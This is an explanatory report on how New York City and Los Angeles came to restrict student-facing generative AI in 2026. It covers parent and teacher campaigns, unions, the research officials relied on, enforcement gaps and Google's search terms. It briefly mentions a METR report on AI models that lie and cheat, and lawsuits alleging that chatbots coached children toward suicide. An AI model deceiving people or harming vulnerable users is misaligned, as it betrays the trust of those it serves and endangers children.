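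Mamdani appointed his 13 panel members on July 28, including three who had served under Adams. The coalition rallied outside their first meeting the next day. *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy* (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026) reports that the meeting ran for nearly five hours and that new members complained about having to vote on contracts immediately after hearing from the public. The mayor now had a majority, but the Oracle vote a few weeks later suggests that he couldn't rely on it.

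### The teachers' unions

The unions' leaders moved toward restrictions later than the teachers in the coalition did. When the city released its draft in March, UFT president Michael Mulgrew gave a friendly statement for the announcement, calling AI "a tool that must be used wisely." The MORE-UFT caucus condemned the draft the same day. It saw AI as a labor issue and argued that the technology would take skill out of teaching and wouldn't solve teachers' heavy workload.

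The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the UFT's national union, was already working with technology companies and runs a $23 million program with three of them to train teachers in AI, according to Shen (2026), in *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?*. On May 27, the day after Samuels's speech, AFT president Randi Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools but continued to support AI for teachers. Less than a year earlier, the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies, Sarah D. Sparks (2026) noted in *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*.

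In June, the state teachers' union announced that its board had voted for age-appropriate limits on screens and student-facing AI. Shortly before the city published its final policy, Mulgrew called AI "a very dangerous thing" and said schools should avoid new products until someone had vetted them, according to Taitt in *No AI until high school*. By then the unions' position on younger students was close to the one the city adopted, but the UFT is not on the coalition's list of members.

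### What the campaigners argued

The campaigners' claims about learning got the most attention, and several went beyond the research. Haimson's petition warns of growing evidence that using AI in education "rewires your brain," then cites an MIT study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, as finding a "significant decrease in brain activity" in students writing essays with AI. The petition loosely describes the study's finding about brain activity, but the study included no children and can't show that anyone's brain was rewired.

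The petition also cites research suggesting that students do worse when AI teaches them instead of a human. The evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. In the Turkish trial, students who practiced with ordinary GPT-4 did worse than students who practiced without AI, but the trial didn't compare AI with a teacher. In the Harvard trial, which compared an AI tutor with a class, students learned more from the tutor.

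A third claim is that a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, "finds no teaching and learning gains from AI use." The petition's text doesn't identify the report. Much of RAND's work on AI in schools consists of surveys asking teachers, principals and students how they use it. If the report is one of those, it didn't test for gains and so can't show that there are none. By the time the petition went online, trials in Nigeria and at Harvard had found some gains.

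Clancy fairly criticized the city's draft for quoting the Brookings report while omitting its conclusion that, for now, the risks of generative AI in children's education "overshadow its benefits." Her own quotation, however, left out the benefits that Brookings saw in narrow, carefully designed AI. Her evidence was weaker at the April rally, where she listed warnings of "cognitive atrophy" and "cognitive debt," terms that describe a worry more than a measured effect. Kaliris Salas-Ramirez, a neuroscientist and parent leader in East Harlem, said that consistent use of AI in education deeply harms brain development. The trials with schoolchildren can't support that claim because they measured test scores and how much students used the tools.

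Haimson was more careful in a December 2025 letter to the panel, *Letter to PEP members on why they should vote down AI products*, writing that research suggests AI "may undermine" students' cognitive development and critical thinking. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time.

In a PACES newsletter, Clancy wrote that once the campaign had won its moratorium, there would be "time for sorting later" between good and bad uses. Her argument puts the burden of proof on the companies and the city, so a pause doesn't require proof of harm. It is strongest for the youngest children, on whom there is almost no research. It is weaker for teenagers, since some trials with them found gains and a pause would hold back useful tools along with useless ones.

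The privacy argument relied more on contracts and law than on experiments. Haimson said some AI products in city schools used student information to improve the product, which New York's student privacy law forbids. She also objected that Amira records children's voices, although the state had advised schools not to collect such data without parents' input. These claims are specific enough for the city to check against each company's privacy policy. The petition goes further and states that most AI programs break the law in this way, but it gives no count.

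Haimson's privacy objection to an optional feature described in the Age of Learning contract was weaker. The feature used AI to make recommendations from test results with students' names removed, and she asked how a company could tailor recommendations to students without knowing who they were. It could give each child a code that only the school can match to a name, though anyone who obtained the matching list could still identify the children.

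She told the panel that companies were advertising AI products to teachers at their work email addresses, and that Google's Gemini offered children help with writing or drawing when they logged in to their Chromebooks. She said the members of the advisory council the city had listened to were mainly department officials and ed tech vendors. Josh Golin, the director of Fairplay, told the April rally that technology companies had already pushed laptops and tablets on schools with "disastrous results." The companies' sales methods are a legitimate concern, but research on laptops mostly shows small gains or none, rather than the disastrous results Golin described.

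The mental health argument relied on chatbots that children use outside school. The petition refers to "romantic relationships" with chatbots and to companies facing lawsuits because their products "coached children into dying by suicide." Families have made that allegation in court, but the petition presents it as fact. The allegation is a good reason to keep companion chatbots away from students, as the city now does even in high school, but it is much less relevant to a program that corrects fractions.

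The petition's environmental section cites an estimate that by 2026 data centers would use as much electricity as a country like Japan or Russia. The estimate covers data centers in general, which also run banking, video streaming and most other online services, so it can't show how much electricity New York's schools would save by giving up AI. Liat Olenick of Climate Families NYC made the more modest argument that the country's largest school system could use its purchasing power to discourage AI's expansion.

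The petition also calls the school phone ban "an overwhelming success." New York's statewide ban was about three months old when the petition appeared. The national study of phone pouches published the following May found that students eventually felt better but their test scores hardly changed.

### Parents and educators who wanted AI

Some New Yorkers did not want a pause. Lisa Marks, whose child was in seventh grade, would have considered the AI high school and thought it would have been good for the city to have the option. Dan Weisberg, a former first deputy chancellor, argued that AI could help teachers identify students who were far behind, diagnose what they needed and plan lessons to help them catch up. The September policy still allows teachers to use AI for some of these tasks.

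Julia Nasef, a high school student on the panel, told the April meeting that many people felt AI was teaching students to care more about results than about learning. But she also said many of her classmates found it helpful for understanding math and science when they used it "intentionally," and she asked for clear guidelines instead of a ban. Faulkner was "concerned about a moratorium" too, but said he didn't know enough about the technology and that nobody had briefed the panel on the research.

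Shael Polakow-Suransky, another former deputy chancellor, had watched a Bronx class use an AI tutor to convert fractions to decimals. He said many of the students eventually got the right answers, but few could show that they understood the idea. Their teacher, he said, was busy fixing technical problems. This is only one classroom, but it resembles the Turkish trial, where students also scored well in practice but learned little.

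### What the city knew about AI in its schools

City officials argued about AI for a year without knowing how much of it their schools used. When Haimson's working group asked in 2025 for a list of the AI products in use, an official refused, citing non-disclosure agreements with the companies. The official also said the city had given AI training materials to more than 84,000 teachers and other staff, but wouldn't share those either.

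By June 2026 it was clear that officials lacked the information themselves. At the Council hearing, they struggled to say how many schools used products with AI, or which ones. Individual schools make most purchases, and the department doesn't always track them. The state comptroller had recently criticized this gap. The department then sent schools a survey about the software they used.

Companies can add AI to software that schools already own, so a list of products would not have been enough. At the July panel meeting, a member asked whether a vendor whose contract included no AI could add it later. An official replied that the city didn't ask vendors that.

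When Mamdani announced the moratorium in September, the city still had little hard data on how much its schools were using AI, according to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC's new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026). Without a baseline, officials will find it hard to measure how much the moratorium reduced AI use.

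## September 2026: how far parents and research explain the two decisions

Parents probably helped bring about both decisions, but the evidence is much stronger in New York. New York City announced its moratorium after almost a year of organized pressure, and several officials who spoke that day thanked parents for it. In Los Angeles, administrators blocked student AI without telling the parents who had been asking for a moratorium. The evidence that research on learning influenced officials is weak in both cities.

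### Who got the credit

Most accounts that month named parents as the main cause of the two decisions. In The New York Times, Dana Goldstein described a movement "driven by parents." Klein wrote in Education Week that both policies "grew out of parent concern over ed-tech use in schools." Chalkbeat's *NYC back to school* (2026) traces New York's policy to "a groundswell of parent pushback." Hidalgo (2026) makes the strongest claim, "Parents forced this," in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, a post for the civic technology group BetaNYC. The city's March guidelines left most student use to individual teachers but prohibited AI for grading and counseling, so Hidalgo exaggerates in saying that they restricted nothing.

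Some politicians also credited parents. "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened," Council Member Rita Joseph told them at the press conference, according to the NYC Mayor's Office. Another council member, Jennifer Gutiérrez, called the policy "a strong testament to parent and community organizing." These statements are some evidence of parents' influence, but politicians like to tell voters that they listened, just as organizers like to claim victories.

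The September 8 Brookings commentary attributes much of the momentum behind limits on student AI use to parents, who no longer trust technology companies, and notes that parents vote. But it calls the roughly 6,500 public comments on New York's draft only "one factor" in the city's decision, and its first argument for slowing down is that AI poses real risks to learning.

Two news outlets emphasized learning. Sequeira wrote that the districts acted "as anxiety over AI's effect on learning intensifies," and Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* introduced the bans by noting that research on AI's educational value is mixed. Neither outlet reported that research had caused the bans. People can worry about learning without having read any research, and teachers can form an opinion from their students' work. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Axios cites, 55 percent of teachers said students mostly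 used AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 54 percent said it made critical thinking harder to build.

In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026), Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, said that New York's parents "got a policy handed to them after the fact." Her criticism fits the final stage, because the September policy arrived eight days before school started and was very different from the March draft that the city had asked for comments on. But parents can influence a decision without seeing the final text. In the same article, Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise called New York's move a "knee-jerk reaction" to fears about AI. A former chancellor had used almost the same words in 2023 about the city's ban on ChatGPT.

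### What New York's campaigners asked for and got

The city only partly met the AIM Coalition's main demands, which appear in Haimson's petition and in a memo to the mayor's transition team, *Moratorium on Generative AI in NYC Public Schools*.

| Demand | September policy |
|---|---|
| A two-year pause | One year, which the city may extend |
| All grades | 2-K through 8th, with limited use in high school |
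| Suspend student-facing AI, including AI built into a curriculum | Granted through 8th grade, with exemptions |
| Suspend AI that mines student data | No separate suspension; products must pass a privacy review |
| No new contracts for products that use AI | Schools may buy software again, with extra review of purchases under $25,000 |
| A process for assessing AI before schools use it | An advisory coalition, and a promise to evaluate more than privacy and security |

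On the day it announced the moratorium, the city reversed one of the campaign's summer gains by letting principals resume buying software after a freeze of nearly two months (Chalkbeat, 2026). *Mamdani to New York City kids* (Gioino, 2026) reported that another group of more than 250 doctors, child development experts and advocacy organizations had asked in April for a five-year pause.

Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher in the AIM Coalition, told Mills Rodrigo that its members were "overall very pleased" with the city's steps. They still objected to the high school pilots, the loose rules for staff and the lack of metrics for judging AI tools. According to Hidalgo, PACES founder Kelly Clancy told The New York Times that the policy existed because parents across the city had spoken out. But she also told Klein that it "does not significantly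 change the material conditions of children" in the city's schools, because the screen limits after second grade are only recommendations.

The best evidence for the campaign's influence is the order of events. The March draft had no grade limits. In September, the city suspended student-facing AI through eighth grade, after Chancellor Samuels had met the coalition and a majority of the City Council had backed the coalition's main demand. The mayor and chancellor did not change in that time, so new leadership can't explain the stricter policy.

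Mamdani gave a different account when a reporter asked how the city had got from the March plan to the September one. He said officials had intended the draft as "the beginning of a conversation," according to the NYC Mayor's Office. The 45-day comment period supports his account. But Samuels would have had no reason to say in May that the city had "missed the mark" if the draft had simply worked as intended. New York City Public Schools also says in its written policy, published as the chancellor's note to families, that the policy reflects feedback from families, educators and students, including comments from the spring.

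Campaigners also had access to officials. At the press conference, the mayor's education adviser didn't directly answer when asked whether the city would disable Google's Gemini on students' Chromebooks. Advocates who had met with city officials told Chalkbeat they had been told it would be shut off. Council Member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints the year before from parents angry that their children were learning to read by talking to AI programs. He said teachers and the principal at the school hadn't wanted the software either.

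Teachers deserve a good share of the credit that commentators gave to parents. Educators sent more of the early comments on the draft than parents did, and teachers such as DeAngelis belonged to the coalition. There is strong evidence that this wider campaign of parents and teachers pushed the city toward a moratorium.

The evidence that campaigners set the New York policy's terms is much weaker. Mamdani said he chose one year so that the city could evaluate the results and then extend or amend the policy. He also said it would be irresponsible not to prepare teenagers for a world full of AI, so the city kept the high school pilots that the campaigners' coalition opposed. On the pilots, the policy is closer to the views of Tech:NYC, a technology industry group. Its president, Julie Samuels, who will serve on the city's advisory coalition, wanted high school students to have more time with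 AI. In the NYC Mayor's Office's announcement, she credited officials with "listening to all sides."

### The Los Angeles committee meeting

On September 1, the Los Angeles newsroom LAist told residents how they could help decide the district's AI policy. Dale's *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (2026) described officials as still reconsidering the matter. Early the next morning, ABC7 Los Angeles' *Will AI be banned in LAUSD classrooms?* (2026) treated a ban as an open question.

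The school board's committee on generative AI met for the first time later that day. The board had created it in June to recommend a policy within the school year, and three of the seven board members sit on it. Parents from Schools Beyond Screens came to ask for a moratorium. Before they could speak, the chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, and the interim chief information officer, Douglas Le, told the committee that the district was already blocking generative AI on student devices.

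The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, had thought the previous year's more permissive policy still applied. "Breaking news here in the committee," she said, according to Blume. Nick Melvoin, who had led the board's work on screen time, said the district should publicize the block, but he was uneasy because the decision "didn't really come from the board." Neither objected to the block itself. Gonez told Dale she substantially agreed with it, though she didn't expect it to be permanent.

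The parents had to change their speeches as they spoke. Sandra Martinez Roe began by asking the district to act, then corrected herself and thanked it. Bridie Lee set aside her prepared statement, thanked the staff for "listening to the evidence, the facts," and suggested that the group's work might be done.

Blume reports that senior administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. Neither Blume nor Dale names the person who gave the order or the date the block began. Sadaqatmal gave Dale only a general reason and cited no study. She said that AI is an emerging technology and that the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the center of its decision.

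The parents are connected to the AI block through the June vote, which their campaign did much to bring about, but the vote didn't require a block. The time limits don't prevent a high school student from spending some of the permitted minutes with a chatbot, and the board didn't adopt the AI moratorium that parents requested at the same meeting.

The block may also have been convenient. Le told the committee that Lightspeed, the software that blocks AI tools, can also record students' screen time and app use "to the second." The district needed that kind of tracking for its new time limits, and blocking a whole category of websites with the same software would have taken little extra work. This is an inference from what the software does, but it would help explain how administrators made such a large change with so little publicity.

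Parents didn't negotiate the AI block or know about it, so it is hard to say they won it directly. More likely, they helped persuade the board to limit screens, and administrators then applied to AI what they took to be the board's wishes. The evidence for this is moderate, since it depends largely on Blume's account of the administrators' reasoning. There is only weak evidence that administrators were responding to the parents' request for an AI moratorium, although they may well have known about the request.

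Los Angeles also reversed New York's order by blocking student AI before consulting the public. In November, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* (Yu, 2026) reported that the district would survey parents, students and staff on how schools should use the technology.

### Politics, unions and distrust of companies

Mamdani's own views probably made New York's campaign easier. He doesn't use AI himself, and he told the press conference that AI companies exist to make a profit. But he doesn't oppose AI altogether. In the summer of 2025 he told business leaders that it could help teachers plan lessons, though he later walked back some of those remarks, according to Touré. In July 2026, *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (McDonough, 2026) described a city government that was adopting the technology even though the mayor avoided using it.

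He had also been in office for nearly three months when his chancellor released the permissive March draft, so his views alone weren't enough to produce a moratorium. They may explain why he listened to the people asking for one, many of whom were his political allies. Klein points out that Utah's heavily Republican legislature had passed its own restrictions a few months earlier, so a district doesn't need a left-wing mayor to restrict classroom AI.

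The influence of teachers' unions may also partly explain New York's decision. The national union's president, Randi Weingarten, had already called for a ban in elementary schools, and on the morning of the announcement she issued a statement supporting the city's policy. The city's own union is a less likely influence. It had no representative at the press conference, and its president, Michael Mulgrew, had recently clashed with Mamdani over several other policies. Mulgrew complained to Chalkbeat that schools would have to work out "after the fact" whether their software complied. In Los Angeles, neither Blume nor Dale mentions union pressure in explaining the block.

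Privacy, one of Mamdani's stated reasons, helps explain why the city is reviewing all its classroom software. It doesn't explain why the moratorium stops after eighth grade, since a policy based mainly on privacy would allow any product that passed the review, at any age. The mayor's comparison with cooking fits the grade limit better. He said a six-year-old is too young to use a stove safely but can learn to by 16.

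Distrust of technology companies is harder to separate from parents' influence, because the campaigners and the mayor both said that companies had put profit before children. Campaigners may have persuaded him, or he may have already agreed with them.

The failure of the Los Angeles district's chatbot, "Ed", gave people good reason to distrust AI companies, and the Brookings commentary lists it among the causes of parents' lost trust. (The commentary says the district was about to roll out Ed, but the district had already launched it.) Ed's failure can't explain the timing of the AI block, though, because the district let older students keep using approved AI tools for two school years after it shut Ed off.

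The June departure of the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, fits the timing better, since new leaders could more easily drop his approach to AI. But nobody Blume or Dale quoted connected his departure to the decision.

Los Angeles seems unlikely to have copied New York, although the two announcements came close together. Axios reports that Los Angeles acted "hours later" than New York, while Chalkbeat puts the Los Angeles announcement on the following day. Blume and Klein both date it to September 2. A district could switch on a web filter in an afternoon, but the Los Angeles block was already working when staff described it, and they linked it to their own board's vote in June. New York is more likely to have borrowed from Los Angeles on screen time, since at least one member of New York's school panel had urged the city to follow the Los Angeles board's April resolution.

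### Places with pressure but no ban

Parents' pressure isn't enough to produce an AI ban, or many more districts would have one. Most educators in Education Week's spring survey said parents' complaints hadn't led their districts to cut spending on classroom technology.

Chicago is a closer comparison because the pressure there was about AI. By early September, about half the candidates for the city's school board had signed a pledge calling for a three-year moratorium on generative AI in classrooms, according to Sequeira. Three years is longer than the pause New York's coalition wanted, but Chicago had no moratorium when New York and Los Angeles acted. To pass one, the candidates who signed would have to win seats in November and have enough votes on the board.

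Officials in both New York and Los Angeles could act without waiting for a vote. New York's mayor has broad control over the schools, and at the April rally campaigners asked him to use it and, in the words of Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*, "break with his schools chancellor." In Los Angeles, administrators needed no new vote to change a web filter. This power to act quickly may explain why similar pressure had produced a pledge in one place and a ban in another, but the comparison doesn't prove it, since Chicago differs from the other two cities in many ways.

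Districts can ban AI without a parents' campaign, as New York and Los Angeles both did soon after ChatGPT's release. Sequeira reports that districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have also blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT, but does not attribute those limits to parents. Bans can therefore come from administrators' own caution as well as from parents' pressure, and that caution may explain more of the Los Angeles decision than the parents' grateful speeches suggest.

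### What research officials used

Mamdani came closest to basing the New York decision on research when he said he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. He was nearly right. The Sierra Leone trial found a gain, but Google helped run it. The trial in Ghana is a possible exception to his claim.

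A lack of proven benefits is a reasonable basis for a pause if companies have to show that their products work before schools use them. But the city didn't clearly apply the same test to the high school pilots. Its published criteria for choosing the five products include privacy, students doing their own thinking, and support for projects, but not a trial showing that students learned more. New York City Public Schools' regular software review covers only privacy and security, though the school system promises to add instructional effectiveness later.

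The written policy links to two publications related to AI and screen time, a policy statement from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Brookings report on students and AI. It lists both at the end as resources for families and doesn't cite either as a reason for the moratorium. The politicians and supporters quoted in the NYC Mayor's Office's announcement mention only two specific reports, neither of which is about how children learn. Assembly Member Jo Anne Simon refers to a report by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, about models that lie and cheat. Julie Samuels cites a report by the real estate company CBRE on the number of technology jobs in New York.

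State Senator Jabari Brisport praised officials for acting on AI without waiting for more research. He said lawmakers had more than a decade of research on phones and social media when they passed the state's phone ban, and he was happy that the city was "not waiting a decade again" to deal with AI.

The grade limit doesn't follow the research closely either. The clearest evidence that an ordinary chatbot can harm schoolchildren's learning comes from Turkish students in grades 9 to 11, where New York still allows some AI. The newest findings that Brookings cites also concern older students. Estonia gave 11th and 12th graders a version of ChatGPT designed to encourage reasoning. In a survey after a year, 73.4 percent of teachers agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it, though the survey didn't measure what students learned.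 Officials could still defend the limit by arguing that younger children have more basic skills to learn and that researchers have hardly studied them.

Research probably had some indirect influence in New York. The March draft did not mention cognitive offloading, but the September policy describes it without using the term, warning that generative AI can make it easier for students "to bypass thinking they need to do themselves." Samuels also said at the press conference that no chatbot could replace a child's "productive struggle," a phrase common in research on learning. He is a former teacher and might have said this without any campaign.

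Haimson's petition provides a more specific route from research to officials. It cited the MIT essay study, and campaigners handed the petition to the mayor's education adviser. Some of the petition's claims were wrong, including that AI "rewires your brain." A misread study can still influence policy, so even good evidence that officials accepted these claims wouldn't show that the research supported their decision.

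In New York, the evidence is weak for direct influence and moderate for indirect influence. In Los Angeles, it is weak for both. The board's screen-time resolution did cite research, mostly about health and recreational screen use, and administrators later relied on the spirit of that policy when they blocked AI. Research on television, social media and video games may therefore have contributed to a ban on chatbots, although none of it tested how chatbots affect learning.

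## September to December 2026: objections, enforcement and new evidence

Critics attacked the New York and Los Angeles limits as soon as officials announced them, some because they wanted students to use AI and others because they wanted stricter rules. Schools had to work out how to keep AI away from students while companies were building it into ordinary software. In November Google told schools that they could not have its search engine without AI, which made this harder.

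### Objections from supporters of classroom AI

Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise objected that the limits would make access to AI unequal. He told Klein that children of middle- and upper-income parents would learn to use AI anyway, while poor children in New York "will be the ones who will suffer."

There is little evidence that poor children will learn less math or reading without AI in school. The best-controlled American trial found no overall gain from a chatbot, and in Sierra Leone the stronger students gained more. Putting AI in every classroom would therefore not necessarily narrow achievement gaps.

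Brizard is more likely to be right about learning to use AI itself. A child who uses a chatbot at home with a parent's help will probably get better at using one. But New York's moratorium lasts one year, and this year's eighth graders will be in high school next September. Students would lose more practice if the city extended the moratorium. They already lose more in Los Angeles, where seniors can't use generative AI on district laptops in their last year before college or a job.

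*NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that other supporters of AI argue more broadly that officials are depriving students of skills they will need after graduation, and that school is the best place to learn those skills because teachers can supervise. Erin Mote, a co-founder of InnovateEDU, the nonprofit that joined New York's AI Policy Lab in 2023, argued in Forbes that prohibition is the absence of governance. *Hot takes on NYC AI ban*, a newsletter from the consultancy Whiteboard Advisors, supports her argument with the history of calculators. Schools distinguished simple calculators from graphing ones, decided when students could use each, and eventually required them on Advanced Placement exams.

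The calculator comparison also supports going slowly. Schools still teach children to add before giving them graphing calculators, and New York's grade limit follows similar reasoning. Brookings similarly answers the preparation argument by saying that students must learn to think before they use tools that think for them or with them. The principle is sensible, but none of the trials compared children who started using AI at 8 with children who started at 14.

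Broad limits could also take away tools that students with disabilities and English learners depend on. Brookings calls the loss of beneficial uses a valid concern, and its task force found promise in assistive technology and real-time translation. New York's exemptions answer most of this objection for students who already have an IEP or a 504 plan, but they do less for struggling readers whom nobody has evaluated. Klein reports that some translation apps and text-to-speech programs now use generative AI. Schools may therefore have to decide case by case which students can keep them.

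### Objections that the limits are too weak

Kelly Clancy of PACES called New York's high school pilots a "gift" to the technology industry. She told Gould that they would not prepare students for the future and would only hand teachers' work to AI. She told Klein that students would be "guinea pigs for big tech" before the city set up any safeguards. That second objection overlooks the time limits and the privacy review. Her case is stronger on evidence of learning, which was not among the city's criteria for choosing the products.

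Fairplay, which wants a five-year ban, praised Los Angeles the day after the announcement. In Fairplay's *Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026), David Monahan urges all schools to pause generative AI "until and unless" someone proves it safe and effective for children. He also states as fact that these products impede learning, but this is too general given the gains in Nigeria and Sierra Leone.

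Monahan's standard creates a practical problem because researchers can't show that an AI tutor works in American elementary schools unless some students there use it. If every district followed his advice without an exception for research, the evidence would have to come from other countries or from after-school programs. A pause that allowed a few controlled trials would avoid this. New York's pilots could supply some evidence, but only about high school students.

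Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, takes a middle position. She thinks districts can and should switch off the most troubling student-facing features. But she prefers rules set by schools or communities to a single rule for a huge district, because families disagree about technology. She told Klein that "right now, we're just not even close" to safe products for schools, and that she hoped the moratoriums would lead to ideas for building them.

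### How AI gets past the limits

Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that a district can't turn off generative AI like a light switch. Some programs now use it to suggest the next word in an email or lay out a presentation. He said that when districts say they are banning it, they probably mean chatbots and tools that will write an essay or solve a math problem. He expects odd cases where nobody is sure whether the rule applies.

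The difficulty depends on how the AI reaches the student.

| Where a student meets AI | What the districts do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's own website | Los Angeles blocks the whole category with a web filter | Sites the filter has not yet classified |
| A feature inside a classroom program | New York has the AI switched off or drops the program | Features that companies add in later updates |
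| A summary above search results | Los Angeles first told students not to interact with it, then blocked it in November | Summaries on other search engines, if schools allow them |
| AI-written text on an ordinary website | Little they can do | Most of it |
| A phone or personal laptop at home | Rules against cheating; appeals to parents | Nearly everything |

New York officials did not publish a list of the 38 programs affected. Chancellor Samuels acknowledged to WNYC, the city's public radio station, that schools might already have other AI tools, especially as companies update old software. He said vendors "absolutely must communicate" such changes. The city therefore depends on companies to report new features, and a teacher may be the first to notice that a reading program has added a chatbot.

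The short notice made this harder. A week and a half before school started, teachers still had no access to the software they typically used, according to Scientific American. Asked about enforcement, Mayor Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to comply.

AI use on homework is harder to control. Education officials told schools to treat AI cheating like plagiarism, with consequences ranging from a meeting with parents to suspension. Teachers told Gould that the cheating was widespread but hard to prove. Samuels promised to work with schools on clearer "detection mechanisms" and asked parents to help at home.

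Detection can go badly wrong even when it sounds accurate. Suppose that students used AI to write 200 of 1,000 essays, and that a detector catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. Then:

AI essays flagged = 200 × 0.80 = 160

honest essays flagged = 800 × 0.05 = 40

share of flagged essays that are honest = 40 ÷ (160 + 40) = 20 percent

One in five accused students would be innocent, so an accusation would be a poor basis for a suspension. Having students write in class, as the Los Angeles teacher Vincent Kirk did, avoids the problem but takes up lesson time.

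Dan Clark, a middle school teacher in St. Louis, expects students to find ways around any block. He told Oliveira, in *New York and Los Angeles Ban Student-Facing AI (For Now)*, that students asked him why his district had recently disabled AI summaries in web searches. He welcomed the question as a chance to discuss what the tool does well and badly. Clancy calls it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try to ban AI because it is everywhere. She thinks bans can push companies to remove their products' worst features. An imperfect block can still reduce how often students use AI in class, although neither New York nor Los Angeles has published figures showing by how much.

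### AI summaries in Google Search

*A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) gives the example of a student who searches Google for "mitochondria" and first sees an AI Overview, with a diagram and a list of functions that cites Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica. Under New York's definition, an overview is generative AI.

AI summaries in search results are also difficult to filter because they appear on the same page as the ordinary results. A web filter that blocks by site can stop a student from opening a chatbot, but blocking the results page would block the search too. A browser plug-in can instead remove the summary before the student sees it. Before November, Los Angeles had relied on telling students not to interact with the summaries, which did not stop them from reading the answers.

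Google's AI search was controversial before either district acted. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, ran 2,600 searches and audited 2,100 of the sources cited in the results, Klein and Langreo reported in July. It rated AI Overview and AI Mode, a more conversational form of search, "unacceptable" for children because of inaccurate answers and missed warning signs of unsafe behavior. Google said it could not reproduce many of the results. It also called the test queries "ambiguous and contrived," according to PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children*. Because the test looked for failures, it can show that they happen but not how often an ordinary fifth grader would encounter one, and it didn't measure learning.

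In August Google opened the Gemini tab in Google Classroom, its platform for assignments, to K–12 students of all ages. Previously only students aged 18 and over could use it. The tab can make flashcards and quizzes, help with writing and math, and generate images. Klein and Langreo reported that it appeared only where a district had already given students access to Gemini or the related Gemini Notebook. New York and Los Angeles announced their limits a few weeks later.

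### Google's November terms

On November 3, 2026, Google partly reversed itself. In *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026), Chris Phillips, its vice president for education, announced that the company would turn off Gemini and Search by default for K–12 students. Administrators could turn on each one separately, but they could not turn on Search without its AI features. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) reports that Phillips told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated."

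Starting in January 2027, schools will have these choices:

| School's choice | Gemini and Gemini Notebook | Search | AI Overview and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the default settings | Off | Off | Off |
| Turn on Search only | Off | On | On |
| Turn on everything | On | On | On |
| Have Search without AI | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |

Google described this as "more choice, not less." That is reasonable for Gemini, because the chatbot will now be off in districts that had overlooked the August change until someone decides to turn it on. But schools lose the choice over Search that New York and Los Angeles most needed.

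Google also plans to make Guided Learning the default in school searches, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026). The Turkish trial suggests that withholding quick answers is reasonable. But the Sierra Leone trial tested Gemini's version of this feature in lessons run by teachers, which is very different from a child searching alone.

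Mamdani responded the next day by accusing Google of using its "monopoly power to force AI into our public schools" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*). Lila Byock of Schools Beyond Screens called the terms "bullying." Jared Cooney Horvath could see a business reason for them but not a learning one.

Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles board's AI committee, raised the matter at its November 13 meeting. She called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*). She also said its timing, two months after the country's two largest districts restricted AI, was no coincidence. Google said it was responding to educators who wanted more control and worried about shortcuts. The complaints about Gemini in Classroom could explain why Google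 changed its default settings, but not why it refused to offer a search engine without AI.

### Los Angeles blocks the summaries

*How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported that the Los Angeles district had said only that it was reviewing Google's announcement. Several members of Schools Beyond Screens spoke at the meeting on Friday, November 13. By Monday, AI Overview had disappeared from students' searches on district devices.

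The district again made no formal announcement. Parents worked out what had happened by sending the group videos of their children's screens, and the district confirmed the change when activists asked. It later described this as a temporary suspension to keep searches "age-appropriate and safe." Bridie Lee said nobody had told the group how the block worked or how long it would last. ABC News reports that the district probably used software from another company.

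The parents may well have influenced this decision, since the change came within three days of their appearance. But Gonez criticized Google at the same meeting, and the district was already reviewing the terms. In September, parents had also learned of a block after administrators put it in place.

Fairfax County, Virginia, has developed plug-ins that remove the summaries, and software companies are competing to sell similar workarounds. Under the January terms, a district would first have to turn on Search, including its AI features, and then hide those features. The workarounds may not last, because Google could break them, even unintentionally, by changing the layout of its results page.

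Some districts are considering other search engines or dropping Google altogether. Leaving would be expensive because many schools also use its Chromebooks, email, documents and Classroom platform. Google also has a lot to lose. Rogelberg reports that schools account for about 60 percent of the Chromebook market, and that in a 2020 internal presentation the company described winning students' loyalty "early, and potentially for life." Google said at the time that the documents misrepresented its work. By early December, Chicago's school district had joined Los Angeles in resisting the terms, according to Altavena.

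### Evidence published since the decisions

The American Psychological Association (APA) published a report on classroom technology on September 3, one day after the announcements. It recommends checking carefully whether products help students learn and identifies generative AI as a particular risk. Nicole Barnes, its lead author, became interested in the subject when she mistook her son's kindergarten homework for a video game. She told Oliveira that too many companies treat engagement and usage figures as proof of learning.

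The Turkish trial, where high practice scores didn't carry over to the exam, supports her warning. But the APA report is an expert recommendation, not a trial, and Barnes doesn't claim that every AI tool fails. She described the two districts' limits as a pause in which schools could ask what a tool does and what its risks are.

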